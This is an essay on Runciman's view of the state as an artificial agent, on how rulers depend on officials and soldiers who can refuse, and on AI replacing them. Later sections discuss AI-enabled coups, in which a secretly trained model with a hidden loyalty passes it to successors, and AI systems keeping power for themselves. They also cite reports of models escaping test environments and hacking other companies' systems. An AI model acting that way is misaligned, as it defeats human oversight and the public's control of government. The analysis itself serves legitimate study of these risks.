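In 2000, Runciman argued that Hobbes's state is a person by fiction and can act only through a representative. This is hard to reconcile with his claim in *The Handover* that the state can act "in its own right". Both may be true if he means only that the results go far beyond anything an official could achieve alone. But then the state gets all its agency from its officials, and calling it an agent means little more than calling it a very powerful organisation. Harrington made the same complaint about Mumford.

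Readers have often missed how limited the claim is. In *Cyborgs Old & New*, Smith praises Runciman for showing that two "artificial intelligences", the state and the corporation, have dominated modern life, although Runciman had denied that Leviathan was one. Runciman contributed to the confusion. In *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (2023), he told the journalist Helen Lewis that Hobbes opens his book by calling the state a robot, and that the state, being "just a bloody robot", has no views about God.

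### Denmark and South Korea

Runciman denies that Rome was a robot, even though the Roman Republic and Empire lasted longer than any state that exists today. He thinks people can copy modern states and corporations in a way that nobody could copy Rome. Denmark and South Korea have very little in common except their prosperity, so he infers that they share a blueprint, a form of organisation that works whoever the people are and wherever they live.

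As this blueprint spread, economies that had barely grown for millennia began to grow quickly, and life expectancy more than doubled. Runciman calls this the First Singularity. He takes the name from futurists who expect AI to bring about "the Singularity", a change in what it is like to be human. He thinks states and corporations have already caused one such change and built the machines that may cause the next.

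In the interview, Runciman uses Amazon to explain why the organisation matters more than the inventor. The idea of selling books by post was about a hundred years old, and Jeff Bezos's genius was for building a company around it. Runciman says that someone with a brilliant idea but no company will gain very little power.

### Given or taken

Runciman writes that "we" built states and corporations for our own convenience. Oliver Eagleton, an editor at *New Left Review*, calls the process a "smash-and-grab" rather than a handover in the *New Statesman* (2023). He asks whether "we" includes the millions of Indians who died because of British colonialism, or the Native Americans whom European settlers massacred.

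Eagleton is right about the title. The Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the taxes of Bengal after its army had beaten his, and nobody consulted the people who would pay them. Hobbes would have said that those who submit to a conqueror to save their lives have authorised him, but few people now would call that a handover. Runciman does list colonial exploitation, along with world wars and ruined environments, among the horrors that states and corporations unleash when they "go wrong". In Bengal, though, the Company was collecting money for its shareholders, as they wanted.

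Eagleton also denies that power passed to a machine. He argues that the state was never independent, and that it served a class of people who wanted open markets and cheap labour. Steve Donoghue makes a related objection in Open Letters Review's *The Handover by David Runciman*, that power shapes states, profit shapes corporations, and neither began as a tool. This seems confused, since an organisation that someone sets up to gain power or profit is a tool for gaining it, but it does raise Eagleton's question of whose tool it is.

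Runciman's answer is partly that people who use an organisation don't always get what they want from it. He remarks to Lewis that everyone has come out of a meeting wondering how it reached its decision. The East India Company's shareholders had a worse surprise when the Company ran out of cash within seven years of gaining Bengal's tax revenues.

Runciman also thinks impersonality is real and mostly good. He says a state that no individual can capture is more efficient and less corrupt, and that Donald Trump is dangerous because he is "hyperpersonalizing the impersonal machine". The example of Trump rather supports Eagleton's suspicion that the independent state is a liberal aspiration that has never existed. If one president can make the state personal, its independence must have depended partly on the restraint of earlier presidents.

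### What made people richer

*Paschal Donohoe reviews David Runciman's The Handover* (Donohoe, 2023), written when Donohoe was an Irish government minister, summarises Runciman's First Singularity as the point at which science gave people power over nature. This is closer to the theory that Runciman needs to refute. Runciman lists the scientific revolution, the Industrial Revolution, capitalism and luck among the usual explanations, and says only that states and corporations "facilitated" the change, which hardly anyone would deny. Elsewhere he says that they built the modern world, which is much harder to show.

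Runciman's own dates don't support his thesis. He places the start of the modern state in the seventeenth century and the rapid growth in the past two hundred years, so something else must explain the delay. The *Australian Book Review* had already questioned the assumption in his earlier book, *Confronting Leviathan*, that Hobbes began a new epoch. Corporations were also slow to spread. Families and partnerships owned most British cotton mills, and Britain had been an industrial country for decades before Parliament made it easy to form a company in the mid-nineteenth century. Corporations did build the canals and railways, but the railways also depended on coal and steam engines.

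Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi also think the Singularity has already happened, or at least begun. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they date it from the Industrial Revolution. They count bureaucracies and markets as "social technologies", systematic ways of reorganising relations among people, but do not attribute everything that followed to them.

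North Korea is a harder case for Runciman than Denmark. It has ministries, a large army and state-run firms, and its people shared a language and a history with South Korea's, yet it is very poor. Runciman's answer, as Eagleton summarises it, is that economies grow only where a strong state and an independent society balance each other, and that too powerful a state leaves people without freedom or a reason to start businesses. This is plausible, but it means that the blueprint doesn't work everywhere and that the society around the state is a good part of the explanation.

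### Whether copying is new

Eagleton doubts that only modern institutions spread from place to place, and points to feudalism, which covered much of the world. Mumford would have doubted it too, because he thought the megamachine spread with kingship to Mesopotamia, India, China and Peru, as kings imposed it by force. *The Myth of the Machine* (Mumford, 1970) adds that every component of the modern megamachine had already existed in the ancient one, "in fact or in dream".

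Rome is an awkward example for Runciman, because the Romans copied institutions too. Surviving parts of bronze tablets show that Rome gave several towns in Spain nearly identical charters in the first century. Runciman could reply that these towns became parts of Rome, whereas a modern country can copy its rivals and stay independent. After 1868, Japan's rulers modelled their navy on Britain's and their constitution largely on Prussia's, though neither country had conquered them.

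But most of the world did not choose its institutions as freely as Japan. Eagleton says that Britain and Bolivia are related by more than "replication", and that understanding such states requires studying the colonialism, wars and revolutions that formed them. Many governments today work through offices that an empire set up by force. Mumford said the megamachine spread in the same way.

India's courts and civil service kept working under an independent government after British rule ended in 1947. This continuity may be new, because Mumford's megamachine collapsed when people lost faith in its king. The Indian case is good evidence for Runciman's claim that a modern state can work under very different people. It is weaker evidence that the state can be copied anywhere, because the officials who carried on already knew how to run it.

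### More than a metaphor

Eagleton complains that Runciman never defines "artificial" and uses it as if it meant "collective". The two words need to be distinguished. A string quartet is collective, but replacing all four players would make it a different quartet. If "machine" means an arrangement that keeps working when the people in it change, a tax office is literally a machine, a quartet is not, and other organisations fall somewhere in between.

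In *Leviathan 2.0* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2023), Bryan Appleyard calls Runciman's state a "mechanical fiction" and quotes Runciman as saying that people believe in it because it is organised to work as efficiently as any machine. This would explain why belief matters for a state but not for a watch. Runciman's explanation also lends considerable support to Donohoe's objection that states and corporations have no life apart from their voters and shareholders.

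The firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 tested how far an organisation can run on its rules. OpenAI's six-member board dismissed him as chief executive, and Runciman told Lewis that it was a bit like being fired by ChatGPT, because the company's odd internal structure had overruled its most powerful man. Altman was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board had the authority to fire him but could not keep the company running without its employees.

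Runciman compares states to AI because he thinks both are agents. Farrell and Shalizi accept the likeness between AI and bureaucracy, but they call it a category error to treat large AI models as agents in the making. They argue that a language model connects its users with the people who wrote the text it was trained on, so it is more like a library or a market than a mind.

That description fits a model answering a question better than an AI agent at work. *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Finn, 2026) refers to recent revelations that advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google escaped their test environments and hacked into other companies' systems, which no library has done. Farrell and Shalizi may still be right that such a model depends on a vast amount of other people's writing, but an agent can depend on others, as a fox depends on rabbits.

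### What AI might free them from

Donoghue thinks the comparison fails because states and corporations cannot exist apart from human beings, while AI increasingly can. Runciman accepts this difference. He writes that states and corporations have so far been unable "to escape entirely from their human origins and make-up", but that thinking machines may change this. He worries that states, corporations and AI systems might turn out to have more in common with one another than with people, and co-operate without them.

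He therefore predicts that relations among states, companies and AI will decide what happens to human beings, more than any direct contest between people and machines. For now he considers states the strongest of the three. He points out to Lewis that the largest technology companies have neither an army nor a currency, and that when Mark Zuckerberg proposed a currency, Libra, the US Treasury stopped it. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests that companies can still resist a government on other matters.

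States might use AI to govern as well as regulate it. According to Eagleton, Runciman expects that giving AI systems more political power would produce better answers to policy questions but less accountability and humanity, and that wider public participation would do the reverse. Runciman seems unwilling to give up accountability and humanity for better answers. TUM's announcement of his Munich lecture, *Digital Democracies lecture series hosts David Runciman* (2024), reports his view that the checks societies place on governments and companies must extend to AI, and that people should not abandon human judgement.

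The historian Jill Lepore also writes about an artificial state, but in a different sense. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *New Yorker Article Explores Civic Life in the Machine Age* describes it as the automation of politics through algorithms on platforms that companies control. Lepore thinks it is damaging democracy, whereas Runciman thinks every modern state is artificial and that people need the state to keep those companies in check.

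That hope is uncertain, because states have their own reasons to remove people from decisions. Runciman compares nuclear deterrence to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who plainly cannot swerve has an advantage over one who can. A government can gain the same advantage by giving the decision to a machine, which has no qualms, but if its rival does the same, neither can back down. Runciman thinks this is why China is investing so heavily in AI weapons, so that in a crisis over Taiwan it can signal that fewer people are involved on its side than on the American side.

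## How states depend on officials, soldiers and taxpayers who can refuse

A government that wants its threats believed has a reason to rely on fewer people to carry them out, because people can refuse orders. Around 1550 Étienne de La Boétie, a French law student, argued that every tyrant was weak because people could refuse to obey.

### Two eyes and two hands

La Boétie wrote in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that a tyrant has "only two eyes, only two hands", and can spy on a whole city only because its people lend him their eyes. La Boétie therefore thought nobody needed to attack the tyrant. If his subjects stopped supporting him, he would fall like a huge statue that has lost its pedestal.

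Mass refusal might work, but a farmer who refuses to pay his taxes alone just loses his cow. La Boétie blamed habit for people's obedience. The first generation submits to force, and its children obey willingly because they have never known anything else. His other explanation, self-interest, is better. The tyrant has to satisfy only five or six people, who share his plunder. Six hundred profit under them, and those six hundred find posts for six thousand more. In the end, almost as many people seem to gain from tyranny as would gain from freedom.

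In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), Hume argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. Hobbes had made much the same point about the powerful in *Behemoth*. Hume thought this was true even of military despots. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who enforced his rule, "like men, by their opinion."

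Hume thought fear could not be the original source of a ruler's power. One man can overpower only a few others by himself, so his power, like the terror of Hobbes's sovereign, rests partly on what Hume called "the presumed opinion of others". A ruler whom nobody supports can therefore survive as long as each subject believes the rest support him, which explains the farmer's difficulty better than habit does.

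Rulers depend on people for at least three things: obedience to orders, the knowledge and skill to run a country, and money. A ruler can have one and lack another. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant, as chancellor. His soldiers obeyed him, but senior officials would not take his instructions, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike cut off much of the city's power and transport. Kapp gave up after four days. In 1933, by contrast, most German officials kept working for Hitler. One difference is that the president had appointed Hitler lawfully, so officials could tell themselves that he had what Hume called a right to power.

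### When soldiers disobey

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of disobedience is *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article by the political scientists Stephan and Chenoweth. They compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. They counted each campaign once, in its peak year. They classed a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had visibly contributed to the result. Of the nonviolent campaigns, 53 per cent succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

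Stephan and Chenoweth also recorded whether the security forces had defected, meaning a large-scale breakdown in carrying out orders. Among campaigns that governments met with violence, defections more than quadrupled the chances of success. They had expected nonviolent campaigns to cause more defections, because soldiers dislike shooting unarmed people, but found no significant effect. Defections occurred in about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of the successful violent ones, so nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without them. In many of the European revolutions of 1989, they suggest, civilian officials may have changed sides when the soldiers did not.

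It is hard to tell how much defections contributed to the successes. Soldiers also try to judge who will win, according to a summary of later research in the Peace Science Digest, and they have good reason to abandon a government that is already falling. The data have only one entry per campaign, so they can't show whether the defections came before or after the government began to fall.

The comparison between peaceful and violent campaigns has drawn heavier criticism. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the eight main regressions in Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book. In three of them, the book had marked the advantage of nonviolence as highly significant, although it was significant only in combination with the number of participants. Dworschak also suspects that the data leave out many peaceful failures, since a protest that police crush in its first week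 is seldom recorded. In his simulations, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main finding.

Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, found that Chenoweth and Stephan's book had misreported some results. They concluded that the data do not clearly support the claim that nonviolence is substantially more effective than violence, but do not show that it backfires either. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables in April 2026. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page lists an August 2026 working paper by the two, "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong".

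This dispute is mainly about whether protesters should take up arms. The link between defection and success is a separate finding, but it comes from the same incomplete list of campaigns.

More recent campaigns have done worse. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 2019 and found almost the same overall success rates, 51 per cent for nonviolent campaigns and 26 per cent for violent ones. Since 2010, however, fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and only 8 per cent of violent ones had succeeded. Chenoweth attributes the decline partly to governments, which may have learned to infiltrate and divide their opponents, but more to the movements, which have become smaller. The average nonviolent campaign drew 2.7 per cent of the population at its peak in the 1990s and 1.3 per cent after 2010. Size matters partly because, as Neu (2018) writes,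 the military becomes more likely to defect as more people take part.

Rulers also organise their forces to guard against disobedience. According to Neu, some dictators promote officers for loyalty, split the army into rival factions or create new forces to counter it. These precautions can make officers resentful, and so less loyal during a large protest.

An army can abandon a ruler without siding with the protesters. openDemocracy's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* reports that in early 2013 senior Egyptian officers were privately asking liberal opposition groups whether they would approve of the army removing President Mohamed Morsi, which it did months later. His removal was more like a popular coup than a refusal by soldiers to shoot protesters.

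Most disobedience is less dramatic than desertion or changing sides. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) found that soldiers are more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support when they face nonviolent campaigns, and more likely to desert or change sides in violent conflicts. Earlier studies counted all these acts together, which may help to explain their mixed results.

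### Six hours in Seoul

At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television. A military decree banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. The constitution required Yoon to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demanded it, so 151 of them had to reach the chamber and vote before soldiers could stop them.

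Officers at the command that controlled the airspace over central Seoul held up the special forces' helicopters for about forty minutes. Troops broke windows to get into the Assembly, but staff had piled furniture in the corridors, and nobody opened fire. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, later testified that Yoon had telephoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the members out. Kwak did not do it. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that he had received a similar order from his own commander and had told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove the members. At about one in the morning, all 190 members present voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

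Many people had obeyed Yoon. The army's chief of staff put his name to the decree, and police closed the Assembly's gates, so some members had to climb the fence. Several ministers later said they had objected beforehand, but they did not stop him. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the Assembly's quick vote to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their duties passively.

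Passivity was enough because the members needed only two and a half hours and had a clear legal way to end the emergency, which protesters in most countries lack. In May 1980 paratroopers from the same special forces command had put down an uprising in Gwangju, where the army killed well over a hundred civilians. The officers of 2024 knew that a court had sentenced Chun Doo-hwan, the general behind that crackdown, to death in 1996, although an appeal court reduced the sentence and the president later pardoned him.

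### The men who stayed in line

In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a case in which refusing was much easier but hardly anyone refused. Reserve Police Battalion 101 was a German unit of just under 500 men, many of them middle-aged workers from Hamburg with little military experience. Browning relied on prosecutors' interrogations of 210 of the men in the 1960s.

On 13 July 1942 the battalion's commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, assembled his men outside the Polish village of Józefów. Visibly upset, he told them to round up the village's Jews, pick out the men who could work, and shoot the women, the children and the old. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. Others got out of the shooting later that day by asking to stop or keeping out of sight. Browning estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of the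 men assigned to the firing squads avoided killing in one of these ways. The rest kept shooting until they had killed about 1,500 people. Over the next sixteen months the battalion took part in shooting at least 38,000 Jews and sent some 45,000 more to the Treblinka death camp.

Fear of punishment explains little of this. Trapp protected the men who stepped out, and Browning knew of no case in which the authorities had severely punished a German for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. He put more weight on conformity, since a man who stepped out left a horrible job to his comrades and risked looking weak in front of them. The historian Daniel Goldhagen read many of the same interrogations and argued in 1996 that the men killed because they hated Jews and thought it right. The policemen were suspects when they testified and had good reason to hide such a belief, so their silence about it is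 weak evidence against Goldhagen. On either account, the refusals saved nobody. It was true that someone else would have done the job, though Arendt did not accept that as an excuse.

The psychologist Stanley Milgram tested obedience in the early 1960s by telling volunteers to give a man in the next room increasingly strong electric shocks. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In one version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the strongest shock. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to continue, only 4 of 40 did. When someone else pressed the switch and the volunteer had a minor task, 37 of 40 took part until the end. Critics have argued that some volunteers saw through the deception, but that would not easily explain why the results differed so much between versions.

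At Józefów, nearly every policeman could see that nearly all the others were staying in line. At the next big massacre, in August 1942, auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war did most of the shooting. Browning thought this made it easier for the German policemen who surrounded the victims.

### Paying for the army

People who never receive an order also have some influence over the state, because it needs them to feed its soldiers. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers built tax offices, treasuries and courts mainly as a by-product of preparing for war. Rulers could seize what they needed, but people hid their goods, moved away or rebelled, so bargaining was often easier.

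A king who took £100,000 from his merchants by force, but spent £60,000 on troops to do it, would keep £40,000. If an assembly of merchants voted him £70,000 and collecting it cost £5,000, he would keep £65,000. In return, the assembly might ask to meet every year and to see how he spent the money. Charles I governed England without Parliament for eleven years, until a war with the Scots left him short of money and he had to summon it in 1640.

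Rulers did not always bargain with the people who paid the taxes. In Russia, which had less commercial wealth to tax, the tsars gave landlords power over the peasants and relied on the landlords to supply taxes and conscripts. Tilly's theory predicts that rulers will bargain with whoever can withhold what they need, as the tsars did with the landlords.

### Oil

States funded by oil offer a test of the theory, because their rulers can pay soldiers without taxing many people. The political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). The more a country relied on oil exports, the less democratic it tended to be, even after he controlled for factors such as income and religion.

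Kuwait shows how oil money might make rulers less dependent on the people who fund them. According to Jill Crystal's *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990), its ruling family once depended on merchants whose money came largely from pearls and trade, and the merchants expected a say in return. Once oil money arrived, the rulers gave the merchants a share of it, and most merchants withdrew from politics. But oil did not end all opposition, since Kuwait later had an elected parliament that often defied the government. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily.

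Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that comparing countries at roughly the same time could mislead, since many oil states were already autocratic before anyone found oil there. They followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the damage to democracy began in the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and kept far more of the income. That would fit Tilly's argument, because oil income can free a ruler from depending on taxpayers only if the ruler receives it. The correlation is still too disputed to show that oil usually causes autocracy.

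Rulers who depend on oil revenue also need people to produce the oil. Iranian oil workers went on strike in the autumn of 1978, and by the end of December exports had stopped. The shah left the country in January, and the army declared itself neutral in February. In December 2002, much of the staff of Venezuela's state oil company walked out to force President Hugo Chávez from office. He dismissed about 18,000 of them, brought in soldiers, retirees and loyal employees, and restored much of the output within months.

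### Replacements

Chávez survived partly because he could replace the people who refused, as Trapp could at Józefów. Even a few replacements can make an order much more likely to be carried out. Suppose an order needs ten people and each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying. If nobody else can do the work, the chance that all ten obey is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. With two replacements available, the chance that at least ten of the twelve obey is about 89 per cent.

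The calculation treats each decision as independent, but people are influenced by what others do. Most of Milgram's volunteers refused once others had, and most of the policemen at Józefów stayed because others did. Refusal has therefore restrained rulers unevenly, and most strongly when they needed many people to co-operate at once. Yoon needed soldiers, pilots and police to act together within a few hours, and he had no time to replace those who delayed. A ruler who can proceed village by village needs only a few willing people each day and can excuse the rest.

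## What changes when officials and soldiers are software

A ruler who replaces a reluctant policeman with a willing one still depends on somebody's willingness. Using software instead might end that dependence. No government had come close to doing this by the end of 2026, but several had begun to give software work that officials and soldiers used to do.

### What governments had handed over by late 2026

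Governments used AI most freely for advice. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates set up an office to draft and revise laws with AI, and in December the Pentagon opened a website where its staff could use commercial AI models. Some officials wanted AI to do much more. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) quotes an American official who was watching Elon Musk's cuts to the federal workforce in February 2025: "Everything that can be machine-automated will be." It also cites the British prime minister's plan, announced that March, for AI to take over some of the work of civil servants.

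Albania made the best-known attempt to hand government decisions to software. Its "minister" Diella began as a chatbot that a state agency built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). It helped people find services and obtain documents on the government's online portal. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama gave it ministerial rank and said it would help make public tenders completely free of corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella.

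It is much less clear whether Diella has ever awarded a contract by itself. In September 2026 Rama told the United Nations that the aim was to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable (Zëri's *Rama* (2026)). By then investigators were looking into an alleged bid-rigging scheme at the agency that had built Diella (ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026)). Katerina Sula had already called Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026). Whatever the investigators find, using a chatbot that cannot take bribes does not rule out corruption, because people can still bribe those who maintain it.

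On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress would have to authorise the command by law, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

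A human four-star officer would lead the command, although its name suggests robots fighting by themselves. The memo also calls for new military careers in robotics. The command's stated mission is mainly to build and sustain cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers, and it does not mention letting them choose their targets. Still, if one operator can run fifty drones, a commander needs the co-operation of fewer people.

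### Whether software can be a public minister

In *Albania's AI Turn*, Hasanaliaj (2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape a state's decisions. One way to answer is to check whether the software fits Hobbes's definition of a public minister, someone the sovereign has authorized to represent the state in some business.

A chatbot that only advises a minister is not itself a minister. Hobbes says the same of human counsellors, because they advise only the sovereign, and nobody can represent the sovereign to himself. An armed drone isn't a minister either, because it commands no one, like the common soldier in *Of the Publique Ministers of Soveraign Power*. Software that gave orders to soldiers would come closer to being a minister by Hobbes's definition, but someone worried about losing people who can refuse orders should worry at least as much about the drone, because it replaces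 a soldier.

Software that decides who wins a contract is harder to classify. Hobbes defines a person by how people consider his words and actions, and people could consider a program's output to be the state's decision. That alone wouldn't make the program an official, since people also treat a rubber stamp's mark as the state's word, and nobody thinks the stamp is an official. The stamp lacks authority because nobody has given it a right to act. A human minister accepts this right along with a duty to obey, and can expect punishment for abusing it.

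To accept a duty in this way, the minister has to make a covenant. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that people cannot make covenants with animals because animals do not understand speech, and so cannot accept or transfer rights. That reason is much weaker for a language model, which can discuss the terms of a contract. A better reason to think software cannot make covenants is that present law gives it no rights or property, so it has nothing to pledge or to lose by breaking its word. It also cannot be an author in Hobbes's sense, since an author has to own the action.

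There are two ways to describe a decision that software makes for a state. Either a human official acts, using the software as an instrument, or the state authorizes the software directly, even though the software cannot be held accountable for what it does.

### One rejected bid

Suppose a ministry uses software to judge bids for repairing a bridge. A builder offers to do the work for €4 million and encloses a valid bank guarantee. The software misreads the date on the guarantee, treats it as expired and rejects her bid, so the contract goes to a rival for €5 million.

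If the official who signed the award is the actor, she has rejected a valid bid in the state's name, much as if she had weighed goods on faulty scales. The builder can claim compensation from the state, and her superiors can ask her why she did not check the date. That seems fair if she had time to check. But if she signed 600 awards and rejections in an eight-hour day, she had 48 seconds for each and little chance of preventing the mistake. Albania's decree goes further and makes a prime minister responsible for whatever Diella does.

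If the software is the actor, the state still owes the builder money as long as the software kept to its commission. *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated* holds that an author is bound only by what the actor does within that commission. The ministry had told the software to reject only expired guarantees, and the builder's had not expired, so she might have to seek the money from the software, which owns nothing. Legislators could make the state liable even when its software exceeds its instructions, as the international articles of 2001 do for disobedient officials.

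The builder could therefore get her money on either reading, but on the second she could not find anyone to question or dismiss. Hobbes blamed a wicked order on the sovereign who gave it. Nobody gave an order in the builder's case, so under his theory nobody is to blame for her loss.

Hobbes describes another kind of author, the surety, who promises to do something if someone else fails to. A ministry could require an insurer to stand surety for each system it uses. This would protect the builder if the ministry delayed or refused payment, but the insurer could not tell her why she had lost.

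The first reading, which treats the official as the actor, is better for citizens if she understands the decision and has time to change it. Otherwise, it only lets the software's builder blame her.

### New planks

If the British Treasury replaced all its clerks with software by 2040, its bondholders would still expect their interest, and a court would probably not accept that the debtor had disappeared with the clerks. Alfenus's ship also remained the same ship after every plank was replaced, but the new planks were wood like the old ones, whereas the Treasury would have replaced people with software.

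In *De Corpore*, Hobbes considered a harder version of this puzzle, in which someone saves the old planks and builds a second ship from them in the same order. If having the same planks makes the second ship the original, and having the same form makes the repaired ship the original, then both are the original ship, which he thought absurd. He concluded that the answer depends on what we are naming. He held that a city stays the same as long as its acts continue to come from the same institution, even if the men change.

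By this test, an automated Treasury would still belong to the same state. If its former clerks moved abroad with copies of the ledgers and claimed to be the real Treasury, they would be like the second ship, and nobody would owe them taxes.

The case is different if software replaces the sovereign as well as the clerks. While Parliament makes the laws, the software still acts for an institution that represents the British people. If Parliament stopped meeting and a program issued laws in its place, citizens could reasonably deny that this was the state they had lived under. Bondholders might still have a claim, since the French revolutionaries accepted the monarchy's debts in 1789, though a later revolutionary government repudiated two thirds of the public debt. But because debts can survive a revolution, citizens could infer little from them about who governs.

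In Hobbes's theory, subjects lend the sovereign their strength. A state staffed by AI could remain the same state, with the same flag and debts, without needing that strength.

### States that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over states without anyone planning it. They say people influence states explicitly, for instance by voting, and implicitly, because states need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They suspect that implicit influence may matter more. It is hard to notice because every state so far has needed people.

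AI could remove the state's need for people one step at a time, and each step would look sensible. A government might automate its army because a rival was doing so, its offices because software costs less, and its police because software does not take bribes or form factions. Income from AI companies might replace taxes on wages.

Suppose a government raises €100 billion a year, of which €72 billion comes from taxes on what ordinary people earn and spend. A national strike that stopped this earning and spending for a month would cost the government €6 billion. If AI companies later paid most of the taxes and ordinary people paid only €12 billion, the same strike would cost it €1 billion. The government could also worry less about police officers joining the strikers, and might be able to predict the strike and stop it before it started.

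Elections might continue, but ministers would choose among options that software had prepared, under laws so complicated that critics needed other software to read them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and say life under it might be comfortable. Under absolute disempowerment, the state has no use for people and treats them as a nuisance, and people struggle to keep even basic freedoms. They think disempowerment across the economy, culture and government could plausibly end in human extinction, because people could no longer secure the resources they need to live.

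Hobbes thought a sovereign could not accidentally give sovereignty to a minister, because a commission could transfer it only through express words. Kulveit and colleagues describe how a sovereign could lose power while keeping the title.

If AI takes most jobs, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income might backfire, because people would depend on the state for their living just when the state stopped needing them.

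One reply is that governments already look after many people they do not need. Retired people do little paid work and no military service, but rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. This is a good reason to doubt that governments care only about useful citizens. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners' votes count because officials and soldiers, among others, would resist a government that ignored an election. A state staffed by AI would be the first real test of whether votes can protect people without that support. Kulveit and colleagues' argument from revenue is also less certain than they suggest, since researchers still dispute whether oil money makes states less democratic.

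Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people hardly fight back in the account given by Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that the account includes feedback, but says this feedback only makes matters worse, when people could also organise against automation and reverse it. They could do so before the harm arrives. Depositors who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, and Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could similarly cause an upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the AI exists.

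Jedlička is probably right that the change would not be smooth. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and stop it, but they answer that competition between countries and between companies would make stopping it hard. Both points could be true at different times. Officials can close a ministry by striking against automation while it still needs them, but if they wait until software does most of the work, a strike may only give the minister a reason to automate the rest.

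### Rule without willing subordinates

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about a faster and more deliberate loss of control. Today, anyone who seizes a country needs soldiers to hold the important buildings and officials to carry out decrees. Davidson et al. think AI could fill both roles.

A head of government could openly replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey him personally. Or someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve him. The model would work normally for the army or the tax office until he needed it, and if it helped train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. A few company executives or officials could also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade better than any opponent. Automating part of the army could be enough, because past coups have succeeded with only a few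 battalions when other forces did not intervene.

When President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, officers delayed the helicopters and a colonel stopped reinforcements from crossing a bridge into the area. Drones controlled only by Yoon would not have depended on the colonel's cooperation. People would still have had to charge and repair them, and those people could have refused, but the coup could have succeeded before their refusal had any effect.

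As a commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out, the leader of such a coup would have to trust AI systems powerful enough to take over a country, at a time when he could not easily use people to control them. The systems might keep power for themselves. That risk should worry a careful plotter, but it does less to protect the public, because rulers have always depended on guards who could kill them, and many people have wanted to rule anyway. If the plotter misjudged the systems and lost power to them, the country would still have lost its government.

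A better reply is that people would see an open attempt long before it succeeded. A president who wanted an army loyal only to himself would have to buy it, and legislators could refuse the money or insist on safeguards. They would find it harder to act against a hidden loyalty, which even the buyer may not know about.

### Substitutes for refusal

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that governments use only law-following AI, which is loyal to its superiors but refuses to do anything illegal. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", an agent that breaks the law whenever its superior wants it to. Earlier writers assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. Current models can read statutes as written, so O'Keefe and colleagues think a model could find and apply the relevant law, and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

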